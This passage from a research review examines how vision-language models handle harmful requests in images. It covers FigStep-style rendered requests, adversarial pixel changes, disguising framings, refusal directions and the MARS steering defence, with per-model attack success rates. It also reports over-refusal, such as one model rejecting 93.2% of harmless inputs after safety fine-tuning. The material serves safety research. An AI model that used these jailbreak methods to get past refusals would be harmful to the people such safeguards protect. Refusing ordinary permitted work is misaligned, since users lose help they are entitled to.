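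In all three groups, the alteration had moved the visual tokens towards "coconut" before they entered the language model. For the resistant photographs, the shift reversed at around layers 15 to 18 of 28 (54% to 64% depth), and "coconut" ended up less likely than for the clean picture. Arokiaraj and colleagues conclude that the language model determines whether the alteration affects the answer. They suspect that the MLPs at these layers cause the reversal, because earlier research found that MLPs add associations learned from text. If so, learned associations about what a picture of a bird is likely to contain would override the alteration.

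They did not test the MLPs, and say that activation patching was not technically feasible with their setup. Their data also give reasons to doubt that the language model makes the decision alone. They sorted the photographs partly by how well the alteration had worked on the vision encoder by itself, so the resistant group consists of photographs whose encoding had moved less towards the target. A linear probe at the projector's output could already separate susceptible from resistant photographs fairly well, scoring 0.858 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. They warn that this score is partly circular because of how they sorted the photographs.

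The nine photographs in the middle row best fit the paper's title, since their encoding was strongly affected and the model still answered correctly. They show no reversal at the final layer. Something other than suppression at layers 15 to 18 must have kept the coconut out of those answers, though nine photographs are too few for a firm conclusion.

Another of the paper's main results looks like a measurement error. Once the model had written "A", the rank of "coconut" was exactly 3,488 for all 200 photographs, altered or not. The researchers call this an architectural constant, but a model that was using the picture to choose its next word should rank "coconut" at least slightly differently for a truck and a bird.

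The layer data suggest that an image can alter the visual tokens without changing the model's answer. Researchers who inspect only the encoder may therefore overestimate how often an image will steer the model. They may also miss an image's effects inside the model if they check only the answer.

### Does the influence pass through reading?

A printed instruction works because the model can read its words. Other models can read the same words, so the instruction has a good chance of working on them too. Adversarial images seem able to steer a model without giving it any words to read.

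The clearest evidence comes from *VISOR* (Phute and Balakrishnan, 2025), which used images to imitate a steering vector in LLaVA-1.5-7B. The images matched the vector's effect when increasing refusal and exceeded it when reducing refusal. A steering vector contains no text, so if pixels can produce a similar effect, their influence can travel from the visual tokens through attention into the hidden states that determine the answer, without the model recognising a word. The images lowered accuracy on 14,000 unrelated exam questions by only 0.1%, so they were not just disrupting the model. However, the experiment measured the model's preference between two prepared answers, and a similar preference doesn't prove that the images and the vector changed the hidden states in the same way.

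The effect of these pixel changes also doesn't seem to depend on a particular language. *Exploring Adversarial Robustness and Safety Alignment in Multilingual Multi-Modal Large Language Models* (2026) found that images optimised with prompts in one language also disrupted answers in others, which suggests that the images act on features the languages share.

The model internally represents a request conveyed by pixel changes differently from a typed one. In *Con Instruction*, Geng, Tran and colleagues (2025) trained linear probes on LLaVA-13B to recognise unsafe requests, then tested them on typed requests and on adversarial images that conveyed such requests without readable text.

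| Layer (of 40) | Accuracy on typed requests | Accuracy on adversarial images |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 74.6% | 66.2% |
| 24 | 76.2% | 69.8% |
| 36 | 87.2% | 72.4% |
| 40 | 83.6% | 70.6% |

The images mostly conveyed the requests. In a separate test with no typed text, at least one of the model's five answers was relevant to the hidden request for 91.7% of the images. So the lower accuracy probably reflects a difference in how the model represents the request, not just a failure to pick it up. But the probes were trained on typed text, with unsafe and safe requests taken from different collections, so they may have relied partly on phrasing that the images lack. Images conveying harmless requests would have been a useful control. The drop alone doesn't show that the model fails to recognise harm. Other researchers have examined that question by measuring how adversarial images shift the hidden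 states.

Evidence from the vision encoder is only indirect. *Beyond Standard Benchmarks* (2026) confirmed that misleading printed words activate particular heads in CLIP, but found no consistent pattern for other images that mislead it. Those images were naturally difficult rather than pixel-optimised. None of these studies tried the direct test, which would be to ablate the heads that a model uses for reading and check whether an adversarial image still works. If it did, its influence would not depend on those heads.

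When Bailey and colleagues confined their pixel changes to a patch that could appear anywhere in the picture, recognisable words and objects emerged in the patch, although nobody had put them there. These patches withstood added noise and image compression much better than faint changes spread over the whole picture. When an optimiser can't rely on exact pixel positions, it may therefore produce changes that work through the model's ability to read.

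## Do models refuse harmful requests in images as often as typed ones?

Most models refuse a harmful request printed in an image, though many refuse it less often than when a user types it. The difference depends heavily on the model, and some tests find that printed requests are refused more often. Any explanation of how refusal works inside these models has to account for that variation as well as the average.

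### Refusal rates for ten open models

Li, Zhang and colleagues introduced the VISAFE-EVAL benchmark in *Do VLMs Share Safety Neurons Across Modalities?* (2026), alongside experiments on the neurons behind refusal. The benchmark has 472 harmful requests, each in 24 versions that combine three kinds of typed query with eight image conditions. They ran it on ten open models with 2 to 32 billion parameters.

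The typed query is the harmful request itself, an unrelated harmless question, or a neutral query that asks for the steps of the activity in the image. The neutral query always has the same wording, so any harmful content must come from the image. The image conditions are no image, a blank canvas, random noise, a harmless photograph, a picture of a harmful scene, and the harmful request written in plain print, in handwriting or as a poster. GPT-4o classifies each answer as a refusal or not.

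The table gives refusal rates in percent, with plain print for the rendered requests.

| Model | Harmful request typed, no image | Neutral query, harmful picture | Neutral query, rendered request | Harmless query, harmful picture | Harmless query, rendered request |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 90.7 | 62.1 | 78.8 | 18.6 | 32.1 |
| Qwen3-VL-2B | 85.6 | 56.3 | 72.3 | 41.6 | 59.9 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 97.0 | 89.2 | 95.1 | 25.4 | 42.9 |
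| Qwen3-VL-32B | 97.8 | 88.7 | 97.6 | 24.8 | 54.5 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 99.6 | 93.4 | 100.0 | 17.5 | 10.6 |
| Qwen3.5-9B-Thinking | 98.5 | 50.8 | 93.9 | 17.5 | 10.8 |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 92.3 | 57.8 | 89.2 | 5.5 | 19.4 |
| InternVL3.5-14B | 90.9 | 55.4 | 87.1 | 8.4 | 18.3 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 94.5 | 89.1 | 99.5 | 17.4 | 32.1 |
| GLM-4.1V-9B-Thinking | 79.2 | 10.4 | 61.7 | 3.5 | 11.7 |

On average, the models refused 92.6% of the typed requests and 87.5% of the rendered ones that came with the neutral query. Eight of the ten refused less often when the request was rendered. GLM-4.1V-9B-Thinking had the largest drop, at 17.5 points. Qwen3-VL-32B and Qwen3.5-9B barely changed, and Gemma-4-31B refused 5 points more often.

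Even the modest average drop may be an overestimate, because Li and colleagues kept only requests that at least eight of the ten models refused when typed and applied no such filter to the rendered versions. The benchmark would therefore keep requests that models happen to refuse only when typed, but exclude those they happen to refuse only in an image.

The judging could bias the result the other way. The judge, GPT-4o, had instructions to count a generic non-answer as a refusal. The neutral query refers to an activity shown in the image, so a model that sees only words there might reply that it can't find one, and the judge might score that as a refusal. The judge's template also includes the typed query and the answer but not the image, so the judge may not have known what the harmful request was.

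When the query was neutral, every model refused pictures of harmful scenes less often than rendered requests. The models refused 65.3% of these pictures on average, but the rate varied widely. Qwen3.5-9B refused 93.4% of them, while the version that reasons before answering refused only 50.8%, although both refused more than 90% of the rendered requests.

### Does refusal follow the words or the harm?

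Li and colleagues conclude that refusal depends on the text a model can extract, not on the harm an image depicts. On this account, the language model learned to refuse from typed examples, and words printed in an image trigger the same response once the model has read them. A picture without words triggers refusal less reliably. The results for typed requests also fit this account, since five of the ten models refused harmful typed requests more than 90% of the time, whatever the image showed.

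However, a picture is usually less specific than a sentence. A picture of someone writing a cheque doesn't show that the user wants to forge one, as a printed question about forging cheques would. A model that recognised depicted harm perfectly might still refuse fewer pictures, because fewer of them clearly convey a harmful request. To separate the two explanations, researchers could ask people to write down the request that each picture suggests, type those requests into the model, and compare the refusal rates.

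The low refusal rates with a harmless query are also only weak evidence that models ignore images. If someone asks for the capital of Peru and attaches a picture of a bomb, even a model that fully understood the picture should name the capital, because the answer gives no help with the bomb.

Models can also extract harmful words from an image without refusing. With the same rendered requests, models refused 87.5% of the time on average when the typed query asked them to act on the image, and 29.2% of the time when it asked about something else. Refusal may depend on what the answer would help someone do, and models may identify harmful help more reliably from words than from pictures.

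Some of the refusals may not be responses to harm. Qwen2.5-VL-7B refused 3.5% of the harmless questions without an image, 18.4% with an unrelated harmless photograph, and 18.6% with a harmful picture. In six of the ten models, the rates for harmless and harmful pictures were within 5 points of each other. An image that doesn't match the question may cause a model to give a confused answer that resembles a refusal. Li and colleagues do not report refusal rates for harmless pictures with the neutral query, so we can't tell how much of the 10% to 93% refusal rates for harmful pictures is a response to harm.

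The two Qwen3.5 models are the clearest exceptions to the account based on extracted text. With a harmless query, they refused about 11% of the time when the image contained a harmful request, no more often than when it contained random noise. They refused more often, 17.5% of the time, when the image was a harmful picture. All ten models refused a harmful request less often when it appeared on a poster than when the same words were in plain print, possibly because the posters were harder to read. The largest drop was in Gemma-4-31B, from 32.1% to 13.6%.

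Repeating a typed harmful request as printed text in an image did not reliably make models refuse more often either. InternVL3.5-8B refused 92.3% of typed requests without an image, but 81.8% when the image repeated the request. Seven of the ten models refused less often with the repeated request, although the difference was small in most of them.

Harmful pictures reduced Qwen2.5-VL-7B's refusal rate for typed requests from 90.7% to 76.9%. In about half the cases where it switched to complying, it referred to the picture first. The picture may have led the model to interpret the request differently, for instance as a question about a scene.

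### Two studies with opposite results

Lee and colleagues, who found that many models follow a statement shown in an image more readily than a typed one, ran a similar comparison with harmful requests. They tested Qwen2.5-VL-32B, InternVL3-38B and LLaVA-v1.6-34B on 13 categories of question from MM-SafetyBench, a public collection that pairs harmful requests with images. Moving the whole instruction into the image raised the attack success rate in 126 of 156 comparisons, and by 7.0 percentage points on average across all of them.

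Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *MMJailBench*, found the reverse. Attacks succeeded 50.7% of the time when the instruction was typed and 40.6% when it was rendered in an image. The researchers gave 16 models 272 harmful requests, combining each request with six framings that disguise its purpose and five kinds of relevant picture, and tested every combination both ways.

| | Lee and colleagues | Wang and colleagues |
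|---|---|---|
| Models | 3 open | 8 open, 8 proprietary |
| Requests | Questions from MM-SafetyBench | Requests in disguising framings |
| Image alongside the typed version | None in one comparison; part of the request in three others | Always a picture related to the request |
| Judge | Not named | GPT-5 |
| Effect of rendering on attack success | +7.0 points | −10.1 points |

Misreading explains only a little of the reversal. In MMJailBench, models misunderstood 4.1% of the rendered instructions and 0.4% of the typed ones. When Wang and colleagues excluded those cases, the success rates were 42.3% for rendered instructions and 50.9% for typed ones, so most of the gap remained. Lee and colleagues did not report misunderstandings in their safety test, but smaller models from the same three families transcribed rendered passages almost perfectly.

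The choice of models explains much more. Wang and colleagues report the size of each model's gap but not its direction. The sizes average 13.3 points while the net gap is 10.1, so at least one model must have been more vulnerable to rendered instructions. Gaps in that direction add up to about 25 points across all the models. The three largest gaps (50.5 points in LLaVA-OneVision-1.5, 34.6 in Kimi K2.5 and 34.3 in Gemini 3 Flash) each exceed that total, so those models must have been more vulnerable to typed instructions. Without them, the average advantage of typed instructions would shrink to about 3 points.

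Lee and colleagues tested none of the three. The MMJailBench models most closely related to two of theirs had small gaps of 0.8 points (Qwen2.5-VL-7B) and 4.6 points (InternVL3-8B). The LLaVA results are harder to reconcile, because rendering made LLaVA-v1.6-34B more vulnerable by an average of 9.3 points and LLaVA-OneVision-1.5 far less vulnerable. These models are from different generations and were trained differently, so they may not be comparable despite the shared name.

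The image beside the typed request also matters. In one of Lee and colleagues' comparisons, the typed version had no image, and rendering raised attack success by 11.6 points. In the other three, the typed version already came with a generated picture, a printed key phrase or both, and rendering raised attack success by only 5.0 to 5.9 points. Part of the 11.6-point increase may therefore come from adding any image at all. Or rendering the rest of the instruction may raise attack success less when the image already contains the most sensitive part.

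The framings used to disguise requests could account for some of the remaining difference. In MMJailBench, the most effective framing succeeded over 40 points more often than the least effective one, a much larger effect than rendering had. Whenever Wang and colleagues rendered a request, they rendered its framing too. If a model is less willing to adopt a role or premise from an image than from the user's own message, the framing would lose some of its force. OpenAI's *Model Spec*, which gives text in images no authority by default, would push a model in that direction. Researchers could test this by typing the framing and rendering only the request. Lee and colleagues do not say what typed words remained beside the rendered instruction, and those words could affect the result just as much.

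The effect may also depend on the kind of request. In Lee and colleagues' study, the largest increases over typed requests without an image were for legal questions (25.6 points), health questions (25.4) and questions about government decisions (21.3). The models already answered roughly half or more of these requests when they were typed. Without these three categories, the average increase falls from 11.6 to 7.9 points. The increase was 2.4 points for illegal activities, which the models nearly always refused in typed form. Rendering therefore appears to have had its largest effects on requests that the models were already fairly willing to answer, though the increases for hate speech and physical harm were also about 16 points each.

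The same study may have counted some harmless answers as successful attacks. For requests about illegal activities, attacks on Qwen2.5-VL-32B were scored as successful 77% of the time when a generated picture replaced the key phrase, but only 3% of the time when the image showed the phrase in print. The picture may have hidden the harmful meaning so well that the model gave a harmless answer, which the judge scored as harmful because it wasn't a refusal.

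Automated judges can differ from each other by as much as these studies' results do. In *Which Image Property Carries the Jailbreak?*, Chen, Dawoud and colleagues (2026) found that judges disagreed by roughly 10 percentage points. If a judge is equally strict with typed and rendered requests, it would not change which kind a single study finds is refused more often. But it might not be equally strict, for example if models tend to describe the image before answering and the judge is more lenient towards such answers. Chen and colleagues also found that attack success on Gemma-3-4B differed by 19 points between images with different padding and borders. That figure comes from one answer per request, but it suggests that layout alone could affect attack success more than moving words into an image does.

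### When pictures weaken refusal

What an accompanying picture shows can also affect whether an attack works. In a separate test by Wang and colleagues, pictures related to the request raised attack success by 8 to 13 points compared with no image, while nature photographs raised it by less than 1 point. This seems to conflict with VISAFE-EVAL, where harmful pictures hardly changed how often most models refused a typed request.

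The choice of requests probably explains some of the conflict. Li and colleagues used plain requests that nearly every model refuses, so a picture would need a strong effect to change the outcome. The framings in MMJailBench had already brought many models close to complying, so even a small effect from a picture could be enough.

Chen and colleagues tested the connection between picture and request more directly. They kept the harmful instructions the same but reassigned the generated scenes so that no picture matched its request. This lowered attack success on Qwen3-VL-8B by about 12 points. The set of scenes didn't change, so the drop must depend on how pictures and requests were paired rather than on how harmful the pictures were overall. They found no clear effect in the other models, some of which were poorly suited to the test. A mismatched harmful picture might also make the model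 more likely to refuse, which would lower attack success even if a matching picture did nothing to raise it.

### From FigStep to recent models

This line of testing goes back to *FigStep* (Gong, Ran and colleagues, 2023), which rendered harmful questions as images and paired them with a neutral typed prompt. The attack succeeded 82.5% of the time on average across six open models. Several of these models were built on safety-trained language models, but most developers had not trained the combined system to refuse harmful images.

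Gong and colleagues suggest that the projector aligns visual tokens with the language model's word vectors in meaning but not in safety, so a model can understand a request rendered as an image without treating it as one to refuse. This fits the behaviour, but FigStep also reworded each request, so its success rate does not isolate the effect of turning words into pixels.

Some newer open models are still highly vulnerable to harmful requests in images. Yousaf, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026), in *Safe in Its Own Words*, reported that FigStep succeeded 81.2% of the time on LLaVA-CoT and 69.8% on R1-OneVision, two models that reason step by step before answering. On a subset of these requests, attacks on LLaVA-CoT succeeded 55.6% of the time when the request was typed and 70.1% when it was rendered as an image. The comparison is not exact, because the typed requests came without an image,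 which also switched off the model's usual reasoning mode.

Warning a model that a request is harmful protected it much better when the request was typed than when it was in an image. Yousaf and colleagues gave three open models a warning that instructed them to refuse, and tested each model on 100 FigStep requests.

| Model, with a warning to refuse | Attack success, typed | Attack success, rendered |
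|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-CoT | 0.0% | 51.5% |
| R1-OneVision | 25.3% | 39.2% |
| MiMo-VL-7B-RL | 2.0% | 21.0% |

With the typed warning, the models should barely have needed to recognise the harm themselves, yet all three still answered many of the requests rendered as images. They may have applied the warning only to the neutral words in the typed prompt. But a more explicit warning to treat text in an image exactly as if the user had typed it did not solve the problem. Even the best of five alternative warnings left attack success at 22.9% on R1-OneVision and 25.2% on LLaVA-CoT.

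Further training was much more effective. Fine-tuning on VLGuard, a collection of safety examples with images, reduced FigStep's success to zero on both LLaVA-CoT and R1-OneVision. But LLaVA-CoT then wrongly rejected 93.2% of harmless inputs, up from 30.7%, on tests that deliberately include words or pictures that look dangerous. Most of the improvement may therefore come from a lower refusal threshold rather than from better recognition of harmful requests in images. Yousaf and colleagues' own training method reduced FigStep's success on LLaVA-CoT to 2.0%, but the model still rejected 55.9% of the harmless inputs.

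### What is known about commercial models

VISAFE-EVAL, the warning experiment, and the safety test by Lee and colleagues cover only open models. The main evidence on commercial models comes from MMJailBench, where attacks succeeded 2.2% of the time on GPT-5 and 9.0% on Claude Sonnet 4.5. Rendering the requests as images changed these rates by only 3.6 and 0.8 percentage points, respectively. Rates this low leave little room for a difference, so the small changes don't show that these models process typed and rendered requests in the same way.

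Gemini 3 Flash, by contrast, complied with roughly 47% of the typed instructions and 13% of the rendered ones (calculated from its average and gap). A commercial model can therefore be much safer with text in images than with typed text. Wang and colleagues do not separate refusals from other failures in Gemini's unsuccessful answers, so it is unclear whether the model recognised more of the rendered requests as harmful or just followed fewer instructions in images.

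Chen and colleagues tested five models, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, with FigStep and three other families of attack. Plain typed requests rarely succeeded on most of the models, with or without an unrelated harmless image, but attack images substantially increased the success rate. These attacks also change how the request is presented, so neither this result nor the original FigStep result shows that the image format alone causes the increase.

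A model can refuse less often without complying more often, so refusal rates and attack success rates can lead to opposite conclusions about whether it is less safe with images. *Jailbreaking Vision-Language Models Through the Visual Modality* (2026) reports that Claude Haiku 4.5 refused 25.8% of the visual versions of one kind of disguised request and 37.9% of the text versions. But it fully complied with 5.4% of the visual versions, compared with 22.2% of the text versions, because it misunderstood about two thirds of the visual ones.

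## Does the refusal direction found on text respond to images?

In text-only chat models, refusal depends largely on the refusal direction, which is the difference between the average hidden states of refused and answered requests. If pictures moved a vision-language model's hidden states along the same direction, safety training on typed requests could carry over to pictures. D'Incà, Sebe and Mancini (2026) found in *Harnessing Textual Refusal Directions for Multimodal Safety* that the hidden states for harmful pictures lie further along this direction than those for harmless ones. But the hidden states for harmless pictures also have a large component along it, which nearly hides the difference in some models.

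### Amplifying a direction learned from typed requests

D'Incà and colleagues gave each model 100 malicious and 100 ordinary requests, all typed and without images. They used the malicious requests that the model refused and the ordinary ones that it answered to calculate a refusal direction for every layer at the last token of the input.

They then asked the models to caption safe and unsafe pictures from a collection called ViSU. While the models did so, the researchers amplified whatever part of the hidden state already lay along the refusal direction:

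h_new = h + α (r · h) r

Here r is the refusal direction scaled to length 1, and α sets the strength of the amplification. With α = 1, the formula doubles the hidden state's component along r. This pushes an input towards refusal if r · h is positive and away from it if r · h is negative, so the effect depends on the hidden state each picture produces before amplification. Arditi and colleagues instead added a fixed amount of r, which pushes every input towards refusal.

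At most layers, amplifying the refusal direction found on text made the models refuse unsafe pictures more often than safe ones. Refusal of unsafe pictures peaked at layer 16 of 36 in Qwen3-VL-8B (44% depth), layer 19 of 36 in InternVL3.5-8B (53%) and layer 31 of 34 in Gemma3-4B (91%). So a direction learned only from text can distinguish harmful pictures from harmless ones.

The intervention was most effective at these peak layers, which are not necessarily where refusal of a picture normally arises. Without the intervention, the models captioned most of the unsafe pictures. Increasing α made Qwen3-VL and InternVL3.5 refuse more safe pictures as well as more unsafe ones, and an α of 2 already made Gemma3 less safe.

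### The component that every image shares

At layer 10 of Gemma3-4B, amplification made the model refuse 96.4% of the safe pictures. When D'Incà and colleagues plotted Gemma3's hidden states at the layer that had best separated the two groups, they found that safe and unsafe pictures alike had a large component along the refusal direction. They measured how well the direction distinguishes the two with a separation score:

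separation = average cos(h, r) for unsafe pictures − average cos(h, r) for safe pictures

The score was low in all three models, and in Gemma3 it was close to zero.

To correct for this, the researchers ran randomly coloured images through each model, averaged their hidden states, and subtracted that average from each picture's hidden state. The coloured images show nothing safe or unsafe, so their average should capture what any image adds to the hidden state, regardless of its content. After the subtraction, the separation score rose in all three models. In Gemma3, unsafe pictures were now closer to the typed requests it refused, and safe pictures were closer to those it answered.

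Suppose, for example, that a hidden state has only two numbers and the refusal direction is (1, 0). A safe picture produces (5, 12) and an unsafe one (9, 12). Their cosines with the refusal direction are 5/13 = 0.38 and 9/15 = 0.60, so the separation is 0.22. Both states have a positive component along the refusal direction, so amplification pushes both pictures towards refusal. If the coloured images average (7, 12), subtracting that average leaves (−2, 0) and (2, 0). The cosines are now −1 and 1, the separation is 2, and amplification pushes only the unsafe picture towards refusal.

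The two pictures are 4 units apart along the refusal direction both before and after the subtraction, because subtracting the same vector from every hidden state never changes the distances between them. The separation score rises because it uses cosines, which depend on the lengths of the hidden states. The safety information was already in the original hidden states, although D'Incà and colleagues say that it was missing and that the correction recovers it. The correction only moves the zero point, which determines which pictures the intervention pushes towards refusal.

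It is also unclear how much of the shared component comes from the image. The hidden states also reflect the captioning prompt, which was not in the typed requests used to find the direction. Running the prompt without an image would help separate its effect from the image's.

In *A Cross-Architecture Audit of Direction-Based Inference-Time Defences in Vision-Language Models*, Yin, Bodin and colleagues (2026) compared the same requests with and without a harmless image. They tested five models, including LLaVA-1.5 and Qwen2.5-VL, at three layers each. In all 15 cases, the image shifted the model's activations in a direction that overlapped with a refusal direction calculated from typed requests, with an average cosine similarity of 0.35.

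In Yin and colleagues' experiment, adding an image moved the hidden states away from refusal. They interpret both of their directions as pointing from refusal towards compliance, and subtracting either one made the models refuse more often on average. Despite the apparent match, the shift is therefore opposite to the one that would confirm the shared component.

The two findings are compatible, because D'Incà and colleagues measured position along the refusal direction, while Yin and colleagues measured the change in position. If an image moves a request from 12 to 9 along that direction, the request is closer to compliance but still has a large component towards refusal. Yin and colleagues also used only requests that the models had refused without an image, so adding an image could only change the outcome from refusal to compliance. Zhang and colleagues found that even a blank image had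 shifted the refusal signal before the answer began in three of the five models they examined.

### What MARS gains and what it costs

D'Incà and colleagues built a safety method called MARS (Modality-Agnostic Refusal Steering) on the corrected hidden states. If μ is the average for the coloured images, the method amounts to

h_new = h + d r, if r · (h − μ) is positive

h_new = h, otherwise

The distance d is measured from the corrected hidden state to the nearer of two averages, one for refused typed requests and one for answered ones. Using this distance keeps the push from moving the hidden state far beyond anything typed requests produce. The published formula both multiplies and divides by the component along r, so the component cancels out and only turns the push on or off.

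MARS intervenes at one layer, selected using typed requests and the coloured images. This was layer 23 in Qwen3-VL-8B, layer 25 in InternVL3.5-8B and layer 26 in Gemma3-4B. None of these is the layer where refusal peaked in the earlier test, so a layer that is effective for steering does not reliably show where refusal happens.

In the table, each cell gives the percentage of safe pictures refused, then the percentage of unsafe pictures refused.

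| Model | No intervention | MARS | MARS without subtracting the coloured-image average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma3-4B | 0.1 / 18.2 | 1.3 / 43.3 | 4.0 / 26.4 |
| Molmo2-8B | 0.1 / 0.2 | 7.3 / 68.1 | 99.2 / 97.1 |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 0.5 / 11.2 | 10.3 / 70.4 | 63.9 / 72.8 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 0.1 / 14.2 | 2.2 / 78.5 | 14.8 / 97.9 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 0.1 / 22.9 | 0.6 / 51.1 | 5.3 / 66.4 |

MARS greatly increased refusal of unsafe pictures in all five models. Without the subtraction, Molmo2 refused nearly everything and InternVL3.5 refused most of the safe pictures. In the two Qwen models, the subtraction reduced refusal of both unsafe and safe pictures and narrowed the gap between the two refusal rates. The component that all images share therefore interferes much more in some models than in others. Averaging 8 coloured images worked nearly as well as averaging 128, so the component seems to vary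 little among such images.

The method had almost no effect on how well four of the five models answered exam questions with pictures, but Qwen3.5-9B's score fell from 50.8% to 38.2% on the MMMU test and from 35.6% to 24.5% on a harder version. Yet this model refused to caption only 0.6% of the safe pictures, the lowest rate of the five. A low refusal rate on safe pictures therefore does not guarantee that the method leaves other abilities intact.

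A text-derived direction isn't enough by itself to make a model reliably refuse unsafe pictures. AdaSteer, an earlier steering method for text models, raised Qwen3-VL-8B's refusal rate on unsafe pictures only from 14.2% to 18.6%. Applying MARS at every layer instead of one reduced the refusal rate on unsafe pictures to below 1% in Gemma3 and Molmo2 and lowered their exam scores.

MARS worked even when the direction came from few refusals. LLaVA-1.5-13B refused only 33% of the malicious typed requests, but MARS still increased its refusal of unsafe pictures by 28.1 percentage points. MARS also worked on harmful videos in some models. Refusal rose from 28.8% to 88.2% in Qwen3-VL-8B, but only from 4.7% to 11.9% in InternVL3.5-8B.

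### Do rendered requests have the same effect?

The ViSU pictures show harm but don't contain printed requests. The analysis of the refusal direction therefore does not establish whether a sentence printed in an image moves the hidden states as far as the same sentence typed, or whether harmless printed sentences would leave them on the side of compliance. A direct test would present harmful and harmless sentences both as typed text and printed in images, then measure the hidden states along the refusal direction in all four cases.

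D'Incà and colleagues came closer to this with HADES, a collection of harmful pictures that also contain printed words. The five models refused 77% to 97% of the time when the typed request was itself harmful, but 17% to 65% when it merely asked how to perform the activity in the image. With MARS, refusal of the second kind of request rose to 59% in Gemma3 and to at least 88% in the other four models.

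All of these inputs were harmful, and each combined a picture with words. The models might have responded to the picture or to the words, and they might have refused harmless printed requests just as often. The researchers counted an answer as a refusal if it contained a stock phrase such as "I'm sorry". For InternVL3.5-8B, they counted 88.3% of answers as refusals, but an automated judge rated only 79.8% of all answers safe, so at least 8.5% of answers contained a refusal phrase but were rated unsafe.

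Yin and colleagues provide better evidence about rendered text, because their tests included FigStep's rendered requests. Without intervention, the models refused 40.9% of these inputs on average. Subtracting the text-derived direction raised the refusal rate to 56.1%, while subtracting a random direction of the same size left it at 40.9%. So a direction found on typed text can affect whether a model refuses a rendered request.

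That improvement may partly reflect how the researchers counted refusals, since they looked only for stock phrases at the start of the answer. They checked this for a related intervention, which subtracts the shift caused by adding an image. When they recounted using a judge model that also detected softer refusals, the models were already refusing 81% to 95% of the harmful inputs across all the attacks before the intervention, and the average gain fell from 41 points to 8.

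*Jailbreaking Vision-Language Models Through the Visual Modality* reports that the refusal signal in the late layers of Qwen3-VL-32B was strongest for harmful typed requests, moderate for harmful images, and much weaker when a harmless object replaced the harmful one in the picture. The drop after the object was replaced suggests that the signal depends on what the picture shows, not just on whether a picture is present.

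### Do images and text share features in general?

Refusal might be a special case, so it helps to know whether models generally represent a concept the same way when it comes from an image as when it comes from text. Researchers have used sparse autoencoders to look for features shared between the two. These are small networks that learn to rebuild a model's hidden states from a large dictionary of features, using only a few at a time. Ideally, each feature stands for one recognisable thing, such as boots.

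Templeton and colleagues (2024) studied Claude 3 Sonnet using sparse autoencoders trained only on text. *Line of Sight* (Rajaram, Schwettmann and colleagues, 2025) reports that some of the features Templeton's team found, including one for the Golden Gate Bridge, also responded to images.

Rajaram and colleagues trained autoencoders on both text and image tokens at five layers of LLaVA-NeXT-7B. Each autoencoder had about 32,000 features, of which around five were active at once. For a sample of features, human raters judged whether the text and images that activated each one had the same meaning. The features for text and images were largely separate, but the proportion shared by both rose in deeper layers. This is consistent with the result from Claude, since a few text features can respond to images in a model where most don't.

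They also tested whether text features could change what the model identifies in an image. They took the difference between the average hidden states for pictures of two kinds of object and added it to the visual tokens. This worked well. Steering a photograph of hay bales towards "pizza", for example, made the model describe a picnic. A difference derived from the objects' names worked no better than a random vector.

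This seems to conflict with the finding that a text-derived refusal direction responds to images, but the studies looked at different positions: Rajaram and colleagues changed the visual tokens, while D'Incà and colleagues measured the last input token, just before the answer begins. The model may represent a pizza differently in pictures and text but still have similar hidden states when it is about to refuse, since image and text requests can lead to the same opening words.

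Rajaram and colleagues offer another explanation for why the text-derived vectors failed. They suggest that text features appear mostly in late layers, when the model no longer uses the visual tokens. As evidence, they found that setting these tokens to zero after layer 12 barely affected the coherence of the model's descriptions. But a coherent description can still be wrong, and Shi and colleagues found that the related LLaVA-1.5-7B needed visual tokens well past layer 12 to read accurately.

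Sparse autoencoders may also make the image and text versions of a concept look more separate than they are. In *Same Concept, Different Directions*, Lee, Kwon and colleagues (2026) trained one autoencoder on image vectors and another on caption vectors from CLIP and similar encoders. For each of 65 kinds of object, they found the image feature and the text feature that best identified it. The average cosine similarity between the two was 0.49, an angle of about 61 degrees. Image and text features differed more than features from two autoencoders trained on the same kind of input, so random variation in training cannot explain the whole difference.

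An autoencoder that handles both kinds of input has a reason to keep such features apart. If it used one direction halfway between the two, it would miss about a quarter of the squared length of each. It can rebuild the vectors more accurately with two separate features. Raters would then see one feature for images and one for text, even though the two directions overlap considerably. (Unrelated directions in spaces this large are nearly perpendicular.)

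The 0.49 figure applies only to the outputs of these encoders. A full vision-language model generally doesn't use CLIP's text encoder, so the angle between image and text features in its language model could be larger or smaller.

### More than one kind of refusal

The direction used in MARS comes from refusals of malicious requests, but in text-only models, other kinds of refusal have their own, overlapping directions. Joad and colleagues used sparse autoencoders to trace the overlap to a core set of features that are active in many kinds of refusal. Other features were specific to one kind or affected the wording of refusals.

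This suggests another possible reason harmless images have a component along the refusal direction. A language model may have learned from text to decline requests about pictures because it couldn't see them. If some of that tendency remains after developers add a vision encoder, an image could activate the shared core of refusal features without the model detecting any harm. Researchers could test this by computing a separate direction for requests beyond the model's abilities and checking whether coloured images align more closely with it than with the safety direction.

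Joad and colleagues also calculated one direction from a mixture of all 11 kinds of refusal. Removing it suppressed refusal broadly in all three of their models, while removing only the safety direction had not. One direction can therefore control most refusals if it comes from varied examples, but this doesn't show whether refusing images takes more directions than refusing text.

A direction can also identify harm accurately without controlling refusal. In *Compositional Unalignment*, Lee, Shu and Xiong (2026) studied requests that are harmful only when combined with a picture. They found directions that separated these requests from harmless inputs almost perfectly, but removing these directions either left most of the model's safe behaviour intact or made its answers incoherent.

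The refusal direction found on typed text can distinguish harmful pictures from harmless ones, and strengthening it makes a model refuse. But D'Incà and colleagues never removed the direction, so their results do not show that a model needs it to refuse an image.

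## Do the same neurons carry refusal for text and images?

A model might use the same neurons to refuse harmful text and harmful images, or separate neurons for each. Li and colleagues looked for these neurons in the ten models whose refusal rates they had measured, by ablating neurons and checking whether the models still refused.

A neuron in this work is a single number that a layer computes at the last input token. Most of the neurons are inside the MLPs. An MLP in these models computes two lists of numbers from the hidden state x, multiplies them entry by entry, and converts the result into an update to the hidden state:

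update = W_down (σ(W_gate x) ⊙ W_up x)

Researchers call the first list the gate, because a value near zero in it cancels the matching value in the second list. Li and colleagues treated the two lists as separate neurons and also included the outputs of the attention blocks, which gave them about a million candidates per model.

### How the search works

To find neurons that respond to harm in typed requests, Li and colleagues gave each model 900 harmful and 900 harmless requests. They kept the harmful requests the model refused and the harmless ones it answered, then used linear probes to find the neurons that differed most between the two groups. This left roughly 2,000 candidates per model.

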